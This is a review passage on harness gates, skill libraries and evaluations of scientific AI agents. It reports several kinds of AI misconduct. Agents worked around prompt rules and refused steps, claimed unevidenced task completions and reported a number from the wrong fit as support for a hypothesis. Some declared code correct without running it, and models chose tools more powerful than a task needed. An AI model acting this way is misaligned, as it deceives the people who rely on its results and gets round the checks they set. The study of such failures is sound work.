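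Checks of form can also reject good work. In one run, an agent recorded evidence for twelve conditions in its plan but added the question number to each label, writing, for example, "Q1_DISCOURSE_EVIDENCE" instead of "DISCOURSE_EVIDENCE". The software required exact matches, so it counted none of the conditions as met. The error appeared only two steps later, when the harness blocked the start of paper writing because it found no supporting evidence. AFS now gives agents the exact labels in advance and lists them again if a label doesn't match.

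### Where a rule can live

The IdeaHorizon team ranks three places where developers can put the same rule. Its example rule is that an experiment must not start until the agent has frozen its plan, or *preregistration*, which sets out what the agent will measure and what would count as an answer. Without this rule, an agent could look at the results first and then choose a test that those results pass.

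| Place | How the rule operates | Developers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions tell the agent to freeze the plan first | Weakest, because agents under pressure repeat the rule and then work around it |
| Later check | Software looks for a frozen plan after the experiment | Weak, because the experiment has already run |
| Harness | Software refuses to start the experiment without a frozen plan | Strong, because the forbidden step cannot happen |

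AFS enforces the rule in several steps:

1. The planning agent writes the plan and asks the harness to freeze it.
2. The harness records the plan's version and checksum in a log that allows only additions.
3. When the orchestrator tries to start an experiment, the harness looks for a frozen plan. If there is none, it refuses and explains what is missing.
4. Before anything runs, the harness compares the experiment's settings with those in the plan.
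5. If the agent wants to change the plan later, it must give a reason and create a new version. The old version stays on record.

A refusal in step 3 wastes very little work because the experiment has not begun. It guarantees a plan exists, but the plan may not be sensible.

The developers say that reliability differs by an order of magnitude between the three places, but they give no compliance rates. A test outside science supports the low rating for prompts. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, banned a financial briefing agent from recommending investments or leaking internal records, and varied only how the system enforced these rules. With the rules only in the prompt, 30 of 120 answers broke them. When code checked each answer and replaced bad ones with text assembled by ordinary software, no violations reached the reader. All 30 violations came from questions designed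 to provoke them, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower.

Governing principles that exist only as text in the prompt are in the weakest place by this ranking. Enforcement by the harness can also be incomplete, because models in AFS sometimes worked around a refused step. A refusal therefore has to cover every route to the same result.

Strict enforcement also makes false alarms more harmful, because an agent cannot ignore a mistaken refusal as it could a mistaken suggestion. The developers therefore require that every strict gate can be satisfied and that its error message explains how. They also decide in advance what happens if a gate cannot read the data it needs. For some gates, wrongly allowing a step does less harm than wrongly blocking it.

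### What replaced the check

The developers kept the old checks as detectors, but these can no longer end a run. The results now go to a reviewer, a separate agent that judges the work against criteria written for that kind of step. The reviewer can read the original transcript, so it does not depend on the other agent's account. If it finds major problems in a paper, the project goes back to the planning agent. The writing agent cannot freeze the paper until the reviewer accepts it.

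Other checks test a record's structure when an agent saves it, because the agent cannot avoid saving its work. Others run when the agent freezes the record, and test whether the agent has met its commitments. If a record fails, the harness rejects it and lists all the problems at once so that the agent can fix them together.

Like the after-the-run quality check, the closing check comes at the end of the work, but the agent can still respond to it. It runs when the agent declares that it has finished, and the harness returns any unmet obligation to the agent as a new turn.

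AFS still refuses to restart a blocked step if neither its inputs nor the project's other records have changed. Without this rule, a writing agent could report that it lacks material, and the orchestrator could restart it with the same material and get the same answer. To detect changes, the harness now records a combined checksum of the project's records, excluding those the blocked step produced. When it refuses a restart, it lists three options: change the earlier work, change the inputs or ask a person.

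In one 131-minute project, checking and packaging the finished evidence took 27 minutes, slightly longer than the simulations, which took 26. Review, writing, planning and coordination took another 30 minutes.

### Two projects without a comparison

The IdeaHorizon team presents two completed projects under the new design as illustrations, not as an evaluation. One was a 50-hour study of warning signals for tipping points. The writing step ran ten times and produced a paper that the reviewer accepted in the fifth round. A researcher gave at least 23 instructions along the way, and the developers did not run the same project under the old system, so this result is hard to compare with the 17 runs that had no completions.

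The other project ran overnight without human involvement. It estimated the temperature at which the two-dimensional Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, loses its magnetization. Physicists know this temperature exactly. The frozen plan predicted that a weighted fit to the simulation data would give an estimate within two standard errors of the exact value. The weighted fit missed by 2.8 standard errors, while an unweighted fit came within 1.17.

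The first complete draft described the weighted fit but reported the unweighted number, and declared the hypothesis supported. Four rounds of automated review missed the mismatch. A person noticed it, and AFS then changed the verdict to refuted.

Freezing the plan helped because it settled in advance which fit counted, but none of the new checks caught the error. Software could have caught it by comparing the number in the paper with the output of the planned fit, which requires no scientific judgment.

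The developers have not tested the system with each gate switched off in turn, or compared it with an ordinary coding agent that has a skill library. They are building a test suite, but four of the five measures in an early version could not distinguish any two configurations. Every result for which the model was recorded came from one model family, DeepSeek V4. A stronger model might make fewer of the errors the gates are meant to stop.

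### Late checks that send work back

The old quality-check layer ran late, but it also ended runs and often measured the wrong thing. The figures cannot separate these causes, so the transcripts do not show that late checks fail in general. Experiments on other agents suggest that the timing mattered less than the lack of a way to go back and correct the work.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking a coding agent's work, using seven models. The largest average gains came from having a second model test the work from a fresh context after the agent finished, and then having the agent repair the problems the second model found. Four versions of this design raised the success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench tasks and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench tasks, and increased the cost by no more than 25%.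 Telling the agent in its system prompt to check its own work raised success by only 3.3 and 3.9 points on the same two benchmarks.

In one task, an agent had to reproduce a COBOL program in Python, and its version passed all the tests the agent had written. The reviewer tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the Python program wrote a minus sign that the COBOL program left out. The agent fixed the error and passed the final test.

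Late checks were less efficient when the agent had to find its own mistakes. Rejecting the finished work and telling the agent to continue raised scores by 2.1 to 6.2 points but increased the cost by 48% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues tested coding, where a reviewer can run the program and try new cases. Reviewers of scientific results often have no such test, as in the Ising project, where the exact answer was nevertheless known.

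Ending a run can do harm even when the check comes early. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on artificial tasks with rules about which tools to use and in what order. In one setting, the harness blocked a forbidden call and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. In another, the harness ended the run after three violations of the same rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was 0.76 with no enforcement, 0.85 with warnings and 0.75 when the harness could end the run. Warnings worked better than ending the run for six of the seven models. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a run that ends early also misses any later required calls.

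Ahn and Kim found a similar drawback in their briefing agent. They also tested a filter that could pass, edit or refuse a finished answer but could not replace it. No violations got through, but only 88 of 120 answers were usable, compared with all 120 when the software could supply a replacement. Both checks ran after the model had written its answer. A research project seldom has a replacement ready, so it usually has to send the work back.

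There is little direct evidence from research agents. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested one on eight tasks, mostly in machine learning. With rules only in the prompt, the agent claimed to have completed all eight tasks, but none of the claims had the required evidence. With a check after execution and limited repair, six tasks passed. Adding a check on the plan before execution raised this to seven and stopped the eighth task before it ran. Chen concludes that both checks are necessary, but the difference is a single task. Chen also counts the two tasks that failed with only the after-execution check as false claims, although the check had flagged both.

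Larger research systems that send work back do finish their projects. *Argus* (2026) reports on six projects in which reviewers asked for 286 revisions and the system returned to an earlier stage 16 times. All six papers reached the point of submission. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each stage in code before the next begins. It produced a complete paper for each of its 36 datasets, but neither result shows that the papers are right.

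Sending work back can also introduce bias. OmniScientist returns to the idea stage when an experiment finds no effect, and every new attempt is another chance to find an effect by luck. Li and colleagues include checks for repeated testing to limit this bias. AFS requires refuted hypotheses and abandoned questions to stay in the paper.

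## Testing skills before they enter a library, in SkillFoundry and CASCADE

A mistake in a stored skill recurs in every run that loads the skill, whereas an agent's own mistake affects one run. If the skill also supplies the gates for that work, the gates may contain the same mistake. A library therefore needs checks on its skills as well as on the agents' output.

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for such mistakes by comparing pairs of runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the same task, either with two different skills or with and without one. They attributed 125 failures to a loaded skill. In 86 of these, a skill that seemed relevant led the agent to omit a required part of the task or do it wrongly. In 87 of the 125, the successful run used another skill, so the skill in the failed run may have been no worse than having none.

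### From published material to a skill in SkillFoundry

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFOUNDRY*, describe a system from Carnegie Mellon University that turns papers, code and documentation into skills. It works in a cycle:

1. The system picks a branch from a tree of scientific topics, favouring branches with plenty of published material but few tested skills.
2. It searches for papers, maintained code, notebooks and official documentation on the topic.
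3. A language model extracts a *contract* from this material. The contract lists the skill's scope, inputs, outputs, steps, required software and sources.
4. The model writes the skill from the contract, with instructions and, where possible, scripts and tests.
5. The system runs the skill and tries it on synthetic data. If the skill needs a computing cluster, the system tests it there too.
6. If a test fails, a model diagnoses the fault, edits the skill or the test, and runs the test again.
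7. The system compares results with and without the skill on a set of cases. If the advantage is weak, it revises the skill and repeats the comparison.
8. It searches its own library and public ones for similar skills. It discards duplicates, merges skills that complement each other and adds the rest to the tree. Later rounds can remove skills that keep failing or add little.

These checks can miss a mistake in the contract. Suppose the model misreads a docking program's manual and concludes that higher scores mean tighter binding. If it then writes a skill that ranks molecules in reverse order and a test that expects that order, the skill will pass.

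Step 6 adds a second risk. A model that can edit either the skill or its test may fix a faulty test, but it may also change a correct test to fit a faulty skill. SkillFoundry uses GPT-5.4 to write skills and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to test and repair them, so the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

### Running and helping

At publication, the library held 286 skills in 27 fields. All of them had passed the required tests, because the system repairs or drops every skill that fails. Shen and colleagues do not report how many candidates the system dropped or how many passed on the first attempt.

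SkillFoundry counts 71.1% of its skills as new because a keyword search of existing libraries found no skill for the same task. This figure measures coverage, not quality, and is too high if the search missed any matches.

The required tests show that a skill runs as its contract describes. Only step 7 tests whether the skill helps, and Shen and colleagues give no results from that step for the library as a whole. They acknowledge that most of the skills have had little testing outside the system and advise caution where reliability matters.

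It takes many trials to show that a skill helps, because an agent's success varies from one attempt to the next. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, propose running the agent with and without the skill on the same newly generated tasks. For each task i they take the difference

Dᵢ = (score with the skill) − (score without it)

and admit the skill only if there is strong evidence that the average difference exceeds a margin set in advance. They estimate that a typical helpful skill needs 56 tasks to pass, or 135 if the library also limits the share of useless skills among everything it admits. SkillsBench, a public benchmark for skills, offers 18 paired results per skill.

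Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. In one set of simulations, a useless skill resubmitted 20 times got through 42.4% of the time when each attempt faced a new, equally strict test. SkillFoundry creates a similar risk by repeatedly revising and comparing skills. The remedy is to divide one error allowance among all versions of a skill. For example, the first version might get a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the second 1.25%, and so on, keeping the total below 5%. In the simulations, a rule of this kind cut the rate to 2.4%.

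### SkillFoundry's results on research tasks

Shen and colleagues tested the library on MoSciBench, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks in six datasets, with an agent running GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Average accuracy rose from 61.2% to 66.7% under the scoring rule in the benchmark's code, and from 43.9% to 53.1% under the rule in its paper. They report gains on every dataset except one about stress in nurses, where accuracy stayed at 80% under the code's rule and 67% under the paper's rule. They suggest that the agent was already doing well on that dataset, although it still got a third of the tasks wrong under the paper's rule.

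The gains are small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with datasets of 13 to 17 tasks each, or 88 in total. If those sizes are right, the skills added about five correct answers under one rule and eight under the other, and some of these could be due to chance.

The agent's code ran successfully on every dataset, with and without skills, so checking only whether the code ran would have caught none of the wrong answers.

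SkillFoundry wrote new skills on request for two genomics tasks. The first task was to identify the types of 228,635 cells from developing human hearts. With the skill, the coding agent Codex labelled 99.2% of the cells instead of 81.1%, and its accuracy rose from 68.5% to 82.9%. If unlabelled cells count as errors, which is unclear, about 84% of the labelled cells were right both with and without the skill, and the skill mainly led Codex to label more cells. SpatialAgent, a specialized system that also used an external reference dataset, reached 87.1% accuracy.

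The second task used scDRS, a method that combines genetic studies with gene activity in single cells to find the cells most relevant to a trait, in this case height. The biomedical agent Biomni ran the analysis three times with the skill and three times without it. Experts rated how complete each analysis was, and Shen and colleagues measured how far its cell scores were from an expert's.

| Run | Error in cell scores | Completeness, out of 7 |
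|---|---|---|
| Without skill, first | 0.16 | 3 |
| Without skill, second | 0.16 | 4 |
| Without skill, third | 0.00 | 4 |
| With skill, first | 0.06 | 6 |
| With skill, second | 0.00 | 7 |
| With skill, third | 0.00 | 3 |

Without the skill, Biomni often omitted a setting that filters out noisy genes, and the program returned scores anyway. A skill can prevent this kind of silent error. But the last run reproduced the expert's scores exactly and still left out much of the analysis, so loading a good skill does not ensure that the agent follows all of it. Three runs per group are also too few to measure the effect well.

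### What CASCADE's 93.3% measures

SkillFoundry builds its library in advance, while CASCADE (Huang, Chen et al., 2025), a system for materials science and chemistry, is meant to build one from experience. The agent first searches its memory for earlier solutions and adapts one if the problem is simple. Otherwise it looks for example code on the web, writes a program and runs it. If the program fails, three debugging agents try to fix it in parallel, and another agent picks the best result. When a user marks an answer as satisfactory, the system saves what it learned.

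The user's approval is therefore the main admission test. In one demonstration, a researcher asked CASCADE for the average voltage of a lithium cobalt oxide battery electrode. CASCADE wrote a script that took the lithium-free structure from a database. The researcher told it to remove the lithium from the original structure instead. CASCADE stored this advice and applied it in a later conversation. A user with less expertise might have approved the first method, and CASCADE could then have reused it in later calculations.

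With GPT-5, CASCADE succeeded in 93.3% of attempts at 116 research tasks, compared with 35.4% without what Huang and colleagues call its evolution mechanisms. The version without them wrote code from the model's own knowledge and ran it once, with no web search or debugging. Memory was off in every version, so the result is evidence about search and debugging within a single task but does not show whether a growing library helps.

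| Version, all with GPT-5 and no memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Code written from the model's knowledge and run once | 35.4% |
| Web search and ordinary debugging | 89.7% |
| CASCADE without code inspection and debugging | 62.6% |
| CASCADE without web search | 85.4% |
| CASCADE | 93.3% |

With GPT-5, CASCADE scored only 3.5 percentage points higher than an agent with ordinary search and debugging. Its advantage averaged 17.5 points across nine models, so the design mattered more for most of the weaker models. The scoring covered only final answers, so a right number from a wrong method counted as a success.

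### Human review in Scientific Agent Skills

*Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library in which people do more of the checking. It has 163 skills in 16 areas, and the company K-Dense wrote 131 of them. A language model usually produces the first draft, then K-Dense staff review the text and try out the procedure if they have the necessary software. Outside contributors wrote another 24 skills, which may have had less review.

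Every skill has a version number, and the library has about ten releases a month. Users can install a fixed release and cite it, so others can find out which instructions an agent had. The maintainers decline skills that are too broad or that duplicate access to a service, because each installed skill makes it harder for an agent to choose the right one.

Automated checks cover the format of all 163 skills. The 105 skills that include scripts also have test suites, but only 20 of these suites run automatically when someone proposes a relevant change. The maintainers are supposed to run the other 85 before each release, and the repository does not record whether they did.

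Kassis and colleagues have not measured whether the library as a whole improves an agent's scientific work. They also point out that no automated check tests whether a skill's procedure is the right one, so human reviewers have to judge that.

### When a skill runs correctly but uses the wrong method

Under one of the library's rules, an experiment that measures 100 cells from each of three mice has a sample size of three, not 300, because cells from the same mouse tend to be alike.

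Suppose a skill ignores this rule when it compares three treated mice with three untreated ones. It runs without errors and gives the same answer every time. But if a tenth of the variation between cells comes from differences between mice, the variance of each group's average is larger than the skill assumes by a factor of

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9

The standard error is then about 3.3 times too small. If the treatment does nothing, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time will give them about 55% of the time.

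Each kind of check can miss a fault like this for a different reason.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | Missing fields, broken file paths | Any fault in the procedure |
| Execution test | Crashes, missing software | A wrong method in working code |
| Synthetic data with no known answer | Unstable output, unsupported inputs | A wrong result that is always the same |
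| Comparison with no skill | Lower or unchanged scores on the test tasks | Errors in the answer key, harm on other tasks |
| User approval | Answers the user can see are wrong | Plausible wrong answers |
| Expert review | Methods the reviewer knows to be wrong | Coding errors, later changes in software |

Synthetic data are much more useful when the test's author knows the right answer. For the mouse skill, a developer could simulate many experiments in which the treatment has no effect and count how often the skill reports an effect. A rate far above 5% would expose the fault. The simulation has to make cells from the same mouse resemble each other, so its author must already understand the problem. SkillFoundry's synthetic tests check that a skill accepts its inputs and gives stable output, which is not enough to expose this fault.

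Comparing results with and without a skill can also expose a wrong method if the answer key is sound. Chettupalli and Dingari tested their procedure in live trials with two models, and it rejected skills that the researchers had written with wrong instructions. The trial tasks had automatic checkers, which many research questions lack. If the answer key wrongly treats cells as independent, a skill that makes the same mistake will look helpful.

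### Repair and removal after admission

A skill can also become wrong after passing its tests, even if nobody edits it. In the *Candida* study, a new version of the genome changed the gene labels, so a skill that listed the old ones would have gone out of date. Skills therefore need retesting when software or databases change.

Some systems also monitor how agents perform after a change. *Dynamic Agent Skills* describes one, PSN, that undoes an edit if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. One extra failure lowers that success rate by 33 percentage points, so PSN can undo a good edit by chance. It would also miss worse performance on other kinds of task.

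Testing each skill separately may not be enough either. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that 70 of 72 skills would have passed an individual test, yet every pair interfered when a model had to apply both in one call. The models had learned these skills through training, so written skills may behave differently. Still, if a library's workflow templates combine several skills, its developers should test the common combinations.

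Removing a faulty skill protects future runs but does not correct past results. If each run records which version of each skill it loaded, researchers can find the affected analyses and repeat them.

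## Controlled comparisons of agents with and without skills

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2026) compared agents with and without skills on the same command-line tasks and recorded which kinds of failure became rarer.

### Failures with and without a skill

One comparison used earlier runs, some successful and some failed, to produce two forms of help from each set of five. *Workflow memory* was a cleaned record of what the agents had done, and a skill was a short written procedure distilled from the same runs. Agents then attempted the tasks with a skill, with workflow memory or with no help. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks came from two versions of Terminal-Bench and from SkillsBench, which includes human-written skills for its tasks.

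In 528 matched sets of three runs, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with a skill, 59.1% with no help and 55.9% with workflow memory. The difference between skills and workflow memory has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.4 percentage points. Skills and workflow memory contained the same experience, so this difference comes from how it was written up. Skills beat no help by only 2.8 points, and a confidence interval of similar width would include zero.

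A language model then gave each run a single label for its outcome.

| Label | No help | With a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Environment failure, such as missing software | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Output in the wrong format | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Background service handled badly | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong algorithm or logic | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Code checked without running it | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Ran out of time | 1.7% | 4.4% |
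| Skill misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 10.0% |

With skills, failures in carrying out or checking the work fell from 197 runs to 124, but failures in applying the guidance, or from outside limits such as time, rose from 19 to 78. Successful runs therefore rose by only 14.

Part of this shift may be a change of label. Each run gets only one label, and if an agent with a skill breaks its environment, the run may be labeled as misapplying the skill. The labels are also somewhat noisy, since about four runs with no skill were labeled as misapplying or ignoring one.

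### Why procedures fix slips better than wrong methods

The correct way to install a program or format a file is usually the same, so a skill can give the exact command for the agent to copy. Choosing the wrong algorithm is harder to prevent, because the agent has to recognize that its method does not suit the problem, and the skill's author cannot foresee every mismatch.

An agent told to run the tests can instead inspect the code and declare it correct without running it. The harness therefore has to enforce the instruction, as AFS does with frozen plans.

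In the docking example, a skill can give the right command for adding hydrogen atoms but cannot show whether the box covers the right pocket of a new protein. Fixing slips also does not prevent most failures, since only about a quarter of those that Rahman and colleagues studied began with faulty actions.

Jiang and colleagues report that skills mostly helped by supplying a usable procedure (65.7% of cases) and rarely by supplying missing facts (4.5%). This is partly because the experiment's skills came from agents' own runs, so they contained little that an agent could not find out for itself. Skills that supply facts can help a great deal, as the lists of codes did in the genetics test by Balis and colleagues.

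Agents given skills made from five successful earlier runs scored 11 to 29 points higher than agents given no help in all six combinations of agent and benchmark, while agents given skills made from five failed runs scored lower than agents given no help in all six. The large gains probably overstate the benefit of skills, because the skills appear to come from earlier attempts at the same tasks.

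The effect of skills also depended on whether their author knew which runs had failed. In one Terminal-Bench setting, Gemini succeeded 50.0% of the time without skills. With skills written from three successful runs and two failed ones, it succeeded 74.6% of the time if the author knew the outcomes and 40.0% if the author did not. Scientific libraries that learn from their own runs could have the same problem, because a silent error makes a failed run look like a success.

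Rewriting can also damage a good skill. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), success fell by 5.0 to 13.3 points after a language model rewrote skills to shorten them. A program that cut sentences but left the rest unchanged caused no such drop.

### Four scientific programs

*SciVisAgentSkills* tests skills directly on scientific software. Visualization researchers wrote one skill each for ParaView, the molecule viewer VMD, the microscopy image viewer napari and TTK, a toolkit for analysing the shape of data. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, attempted 108 tasks three times with the skills and three times without. In one group of tasks, the agent had to identify an unnamed object in three-dimensional data, using the ParaView skill. The scores below are out of 100.

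| Tasks | Claude Code, without → with skills | Codex, without → with skills |
|---|---|---|
| ParaView | 62.6 → 73.9 | 60.2 → 66.7 |
| VMD | 61.5 → 64.3 | 62.3 → 73.1 |
| napari | 52.8 → 59.0 | 41.9 → 55.0 |
| TTK | 45.2 → 73.6 | 76.4 → 83.7 |
| Object identification | 41.5 → 69.1 | 43.3 → 47.8 |

All ten scores rose, though some of the smaller gains could be chance. For example, Claude Code's napari score rose by 6.1 points, but its standard deviation across the three runs without skills was 9.8. The share of runs that finished without an execution error rose in only five of the ten comparisons and fell in four. On object identification, Codex scored higher with the skill but completed 80% of its runs, compared with 93% without it. Judging the skills by completion rates would therefore have been misleading.

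Many of the skills' instructions address operational slips. They pin the software version, explain how to draw images without a display, and tell the agent to capture only the image, not the whole napari window. The researchers left out solutions to the test tasks, but the team that wrote the skills also helped build the benchmark, so the skills may suit it unusually well.

Across all the tasks, the skills reduced the text the model read by about 14% for Claude Code and 15% for Codex. Nearly all of Codex's reduction came from TTK and object identification. On napari, Codex read 68% more text with the skill than without it, possibly because it kept returning to the skill's instructions. On the ParaView tasks, Claude Code wrote about three quarters less text with the skill. These counts treat cached text the same as new text, so they do not directly measure differences in cost.

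### Finding the right skill

In these experiments, someone had already matched the skills to the tasks. Kassis and colleagues cite two studies in which the benefit shrinks under other conditions. In the first, *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents had to choose or find their own skills for 84 SkillsBench tasks. The full collection held 34,198 skills from public software repositories.

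| Skills available to Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with an instruction to load them | 55.4% |
| The right skills, with loading left to the agent | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Search of the full collection, including the right skills | 40.1% |
| Search of the collection without the right skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

The gain from skills fell from 20 points to 3 in the most realistic setting. The largest drop came from adding irrelevant skills, even though the right ones were still available. The agent loaded all the right skills in 49% of runs when only those were available, and in 31% when irrelevant ones were added. In the most realistic setting it loaded any skill in only 16% of runs, so most of those runs were effectively without skills.

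Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse in this setting than with no skills. The top of the scale is also unusually favourable. For example, the skills for a task about finding which days a river flooded include the name of the data service, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days.

Opus's score rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when it tried the task first and then rewrote the skills it had found. The same procedure did not help when the collection lacked the right skills, and it lowered Kimi's score from 33.5% to 26.7%.

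Jiang and colleagues found a different pattern when they enlarged the set of available skills from 5 to 100. The share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the success rate stayed between 36% and 39%. Agents opened many skills, and the right one was often among them, so the larger set mainly gave them more to read. The flat success rate could also mean that the skills contributed little, however many were available.

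In a separate test with five skills on offer, agents chose correctly 78% of the time when the alternatives were random, but 53% when they were similar. Scientific libraries contain many similar skills. Kassis and colleagues found that the two most similar descriptions in their own library were those of the chemistry toolkits datamol and RDKit. Agents choose from descriptions with a median length of 67 tokens, so 33 of the library's descriptions name a similar skill to help them choose. Kassis and colleagues also advise users to install only the skills a project needs.

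A layered library could make it easier for an agent to choose skills. If a workflow template names the tools for each step, the agent chooses one template instead of a dozen separate skills. But a wrong choice of template would affect the whole run. None of these experiments tests this arrangement.

### Tools that already check their outputs

The second study, *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026), reanalysed 180 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden code. The model's tools checked every request against a schema and returned structured results. The written guidance ranged from almost none to 4,147 lines.

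The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts with the least guidance and 39 of 45 with the most. Chacko and colleagues propose that the tools' feedback had already corrected the mistakes that skills would otherwise prevent.

There are too few data to establish this explanation. The 8.9-point gain has a 95% confidence interval from −6.8 to 24.6, which includes the average gain of 16.2 points reported in an earlier version of SkillsBench. The agent also succeeded in 78% of attempts with minimal guidance, which left little room for improvement. All the runs used the same strict tools, so testing the explanation would require some runs with less strict ones. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose such a test.

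Even if they are right, the effect may be weaker in science. An agent that submits a code learns within seconds whether it is correct, but a docking program gives no such signal. Strict tools may replace the part of a skill that explains how to call a program, but not the part that explains how to judge the result.

### Staying within a skill's limits

An agent can also choose a skill with more power than the task needs, or go beyond the skill it has. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for both errors in email, online shopping and file management. Each area had 20 skills at five levels of power, from reading to bulk changes. A request often had both a narrow solution and a broader, more convenient one.

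In the first test, models had to pick a skill from short descriptions. They failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, nearly always by choosing a skill that was too powerful. When the request made the required scope clear, the failure rate fell to between 3.3% and 16.7%. In the second test, the models received a skill with its limits stated in plain language and had to pick tools for the job. They failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of requests.

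Combining the two tests gives a rough success rate for the whole process. Claude Opus 4.7 made exactly the right choice 54.8% of the time in the first test and 26.1% in the second:

0.548 × 0.261 ≈ 0.143

That 14.3% was the best result of the ten. The multiplication assumes that the two choices are independent.

The second test counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as exceeding the limits, even if it did no harm. The prompts did not ask models to use as little power as possible, and the models only named tools without running them. The results therefore show which tools models choose by default, not how often they would cause damage.

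In science, the parallel would be an agent that needs to correct one faulty reading but chooses a skill that rewrites the whole data set. Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model should enforce a skill's limits. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in both tests, so stronger models were not reliably better.

### How much depends on the model

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) seems to pose the most serious challenge to skill libraries. It analyses more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific areas, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown chemicals. The base model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, and the *scaffold* (usually another word for the harness) accounted for 1.5%.

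They began by giving each model separate questions on the knowledge and the reasoning that each area requires. A standard formula from educational testing turned the answers into ability scores:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A second statistical model used these abilities, the task and the scaffold to predict success in the actual runs. Reasoning ability alone accounted for the 41.4%, and the type and scope of the task accounted for another 30.1%. These figures are shares of the variance that the statistical model could explain, although *Research-Native by Construction* cites them as shares of outcome variance.

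The experiment compared only two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool requests in one stream of text. In structured tool calling, the model's provider separates out the tool requests. Both used the same tools and basic loop. Neither added a skill library, workflow templates, gates between steps or recovery from a checkpoint. The study treats tools as part of the environment, so a better tool wrapper would not have counted as a better scaffold.

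A share of variance also depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose to compare. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, differ widely in ability, whereas the two scaffolds are nearly alike. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), on a bioinformatics agent, made almost the reverse comparison and found that skills had a larger effect than the choice of model. Three models in the same harness scored within 5.4 points of each other. Removing the bioinformatics skills lowered the score by 19.0 points, and removing all skills lowered it by 36.6. These drops may overstate what skills would contribute to other systems, because the developers had built the rest of this one around its skills.

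*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) made a broader comparison, using 166 sets of coding-agent results on SWE-bench. It attributed 53% of the variance in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pairing. Many models and scaffolds appeared only once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Among those that appeared in several combinations, the model accounted for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. The model had the largest share in both analyses, but the scaffold's share was still well above 1.5%.

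The 1.5% figure is therefore evidence against changing the format of tool calls, not against layered libraries. Another result from Ríos-García and colleagues is more relevant to libraries. They tried longer tool descriptions that included examples, known limitations and advice on combining tools. Description length explained only 0.1% of the variance, so adding documentation to a wrapper may achieve little.

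They also started some runs with the first steps of an earlier successful run. In tasks with a known procedure, such as building a machine-learning model, one or two good steps improved results. In tasks where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, results improved only when the agent received almost the whole solution. This fits the finding of Jiang and colleagues that skills help less with wrong methods.

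Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the runs analysed for reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix this, but they did not test a scaffold designed to do so. Such a scaffold could, for example, block a conclusion until a separate reviewer has compared it with every test result. The AFS developers cite the study in support of enforced rules of this kind, but it provides no evidence for or against them.

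### Whether stronger models need skills less

Whether skills help agents depends partly on how one measures the benefit. Liu and colleagues told three models to load the right skills, and the results support opposite conclusions under different measures.

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Gain relative to starting score | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
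| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 55.4% | 20.0 | 56% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.5% | 41.2% | 20.7 | 101% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 38.5% | 16.7 | 77% | 21% |

The strongest model improved least relative to its starting score, but the skills removed a larger share of its failures than of the other models'.

Other results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports larger relative gains for smaller models. *Dynamic Agent Skills* found the same pattern in several studies but treats it as a hypothesis because the studies measured gains differently. On the investment tasks in *FinSkillBench* (2026), skills raised the older GPT-4.1's score by 0.405 but GPT-5.4's by only 0.091. The largest gains came on subtasks that models could barely do without help.

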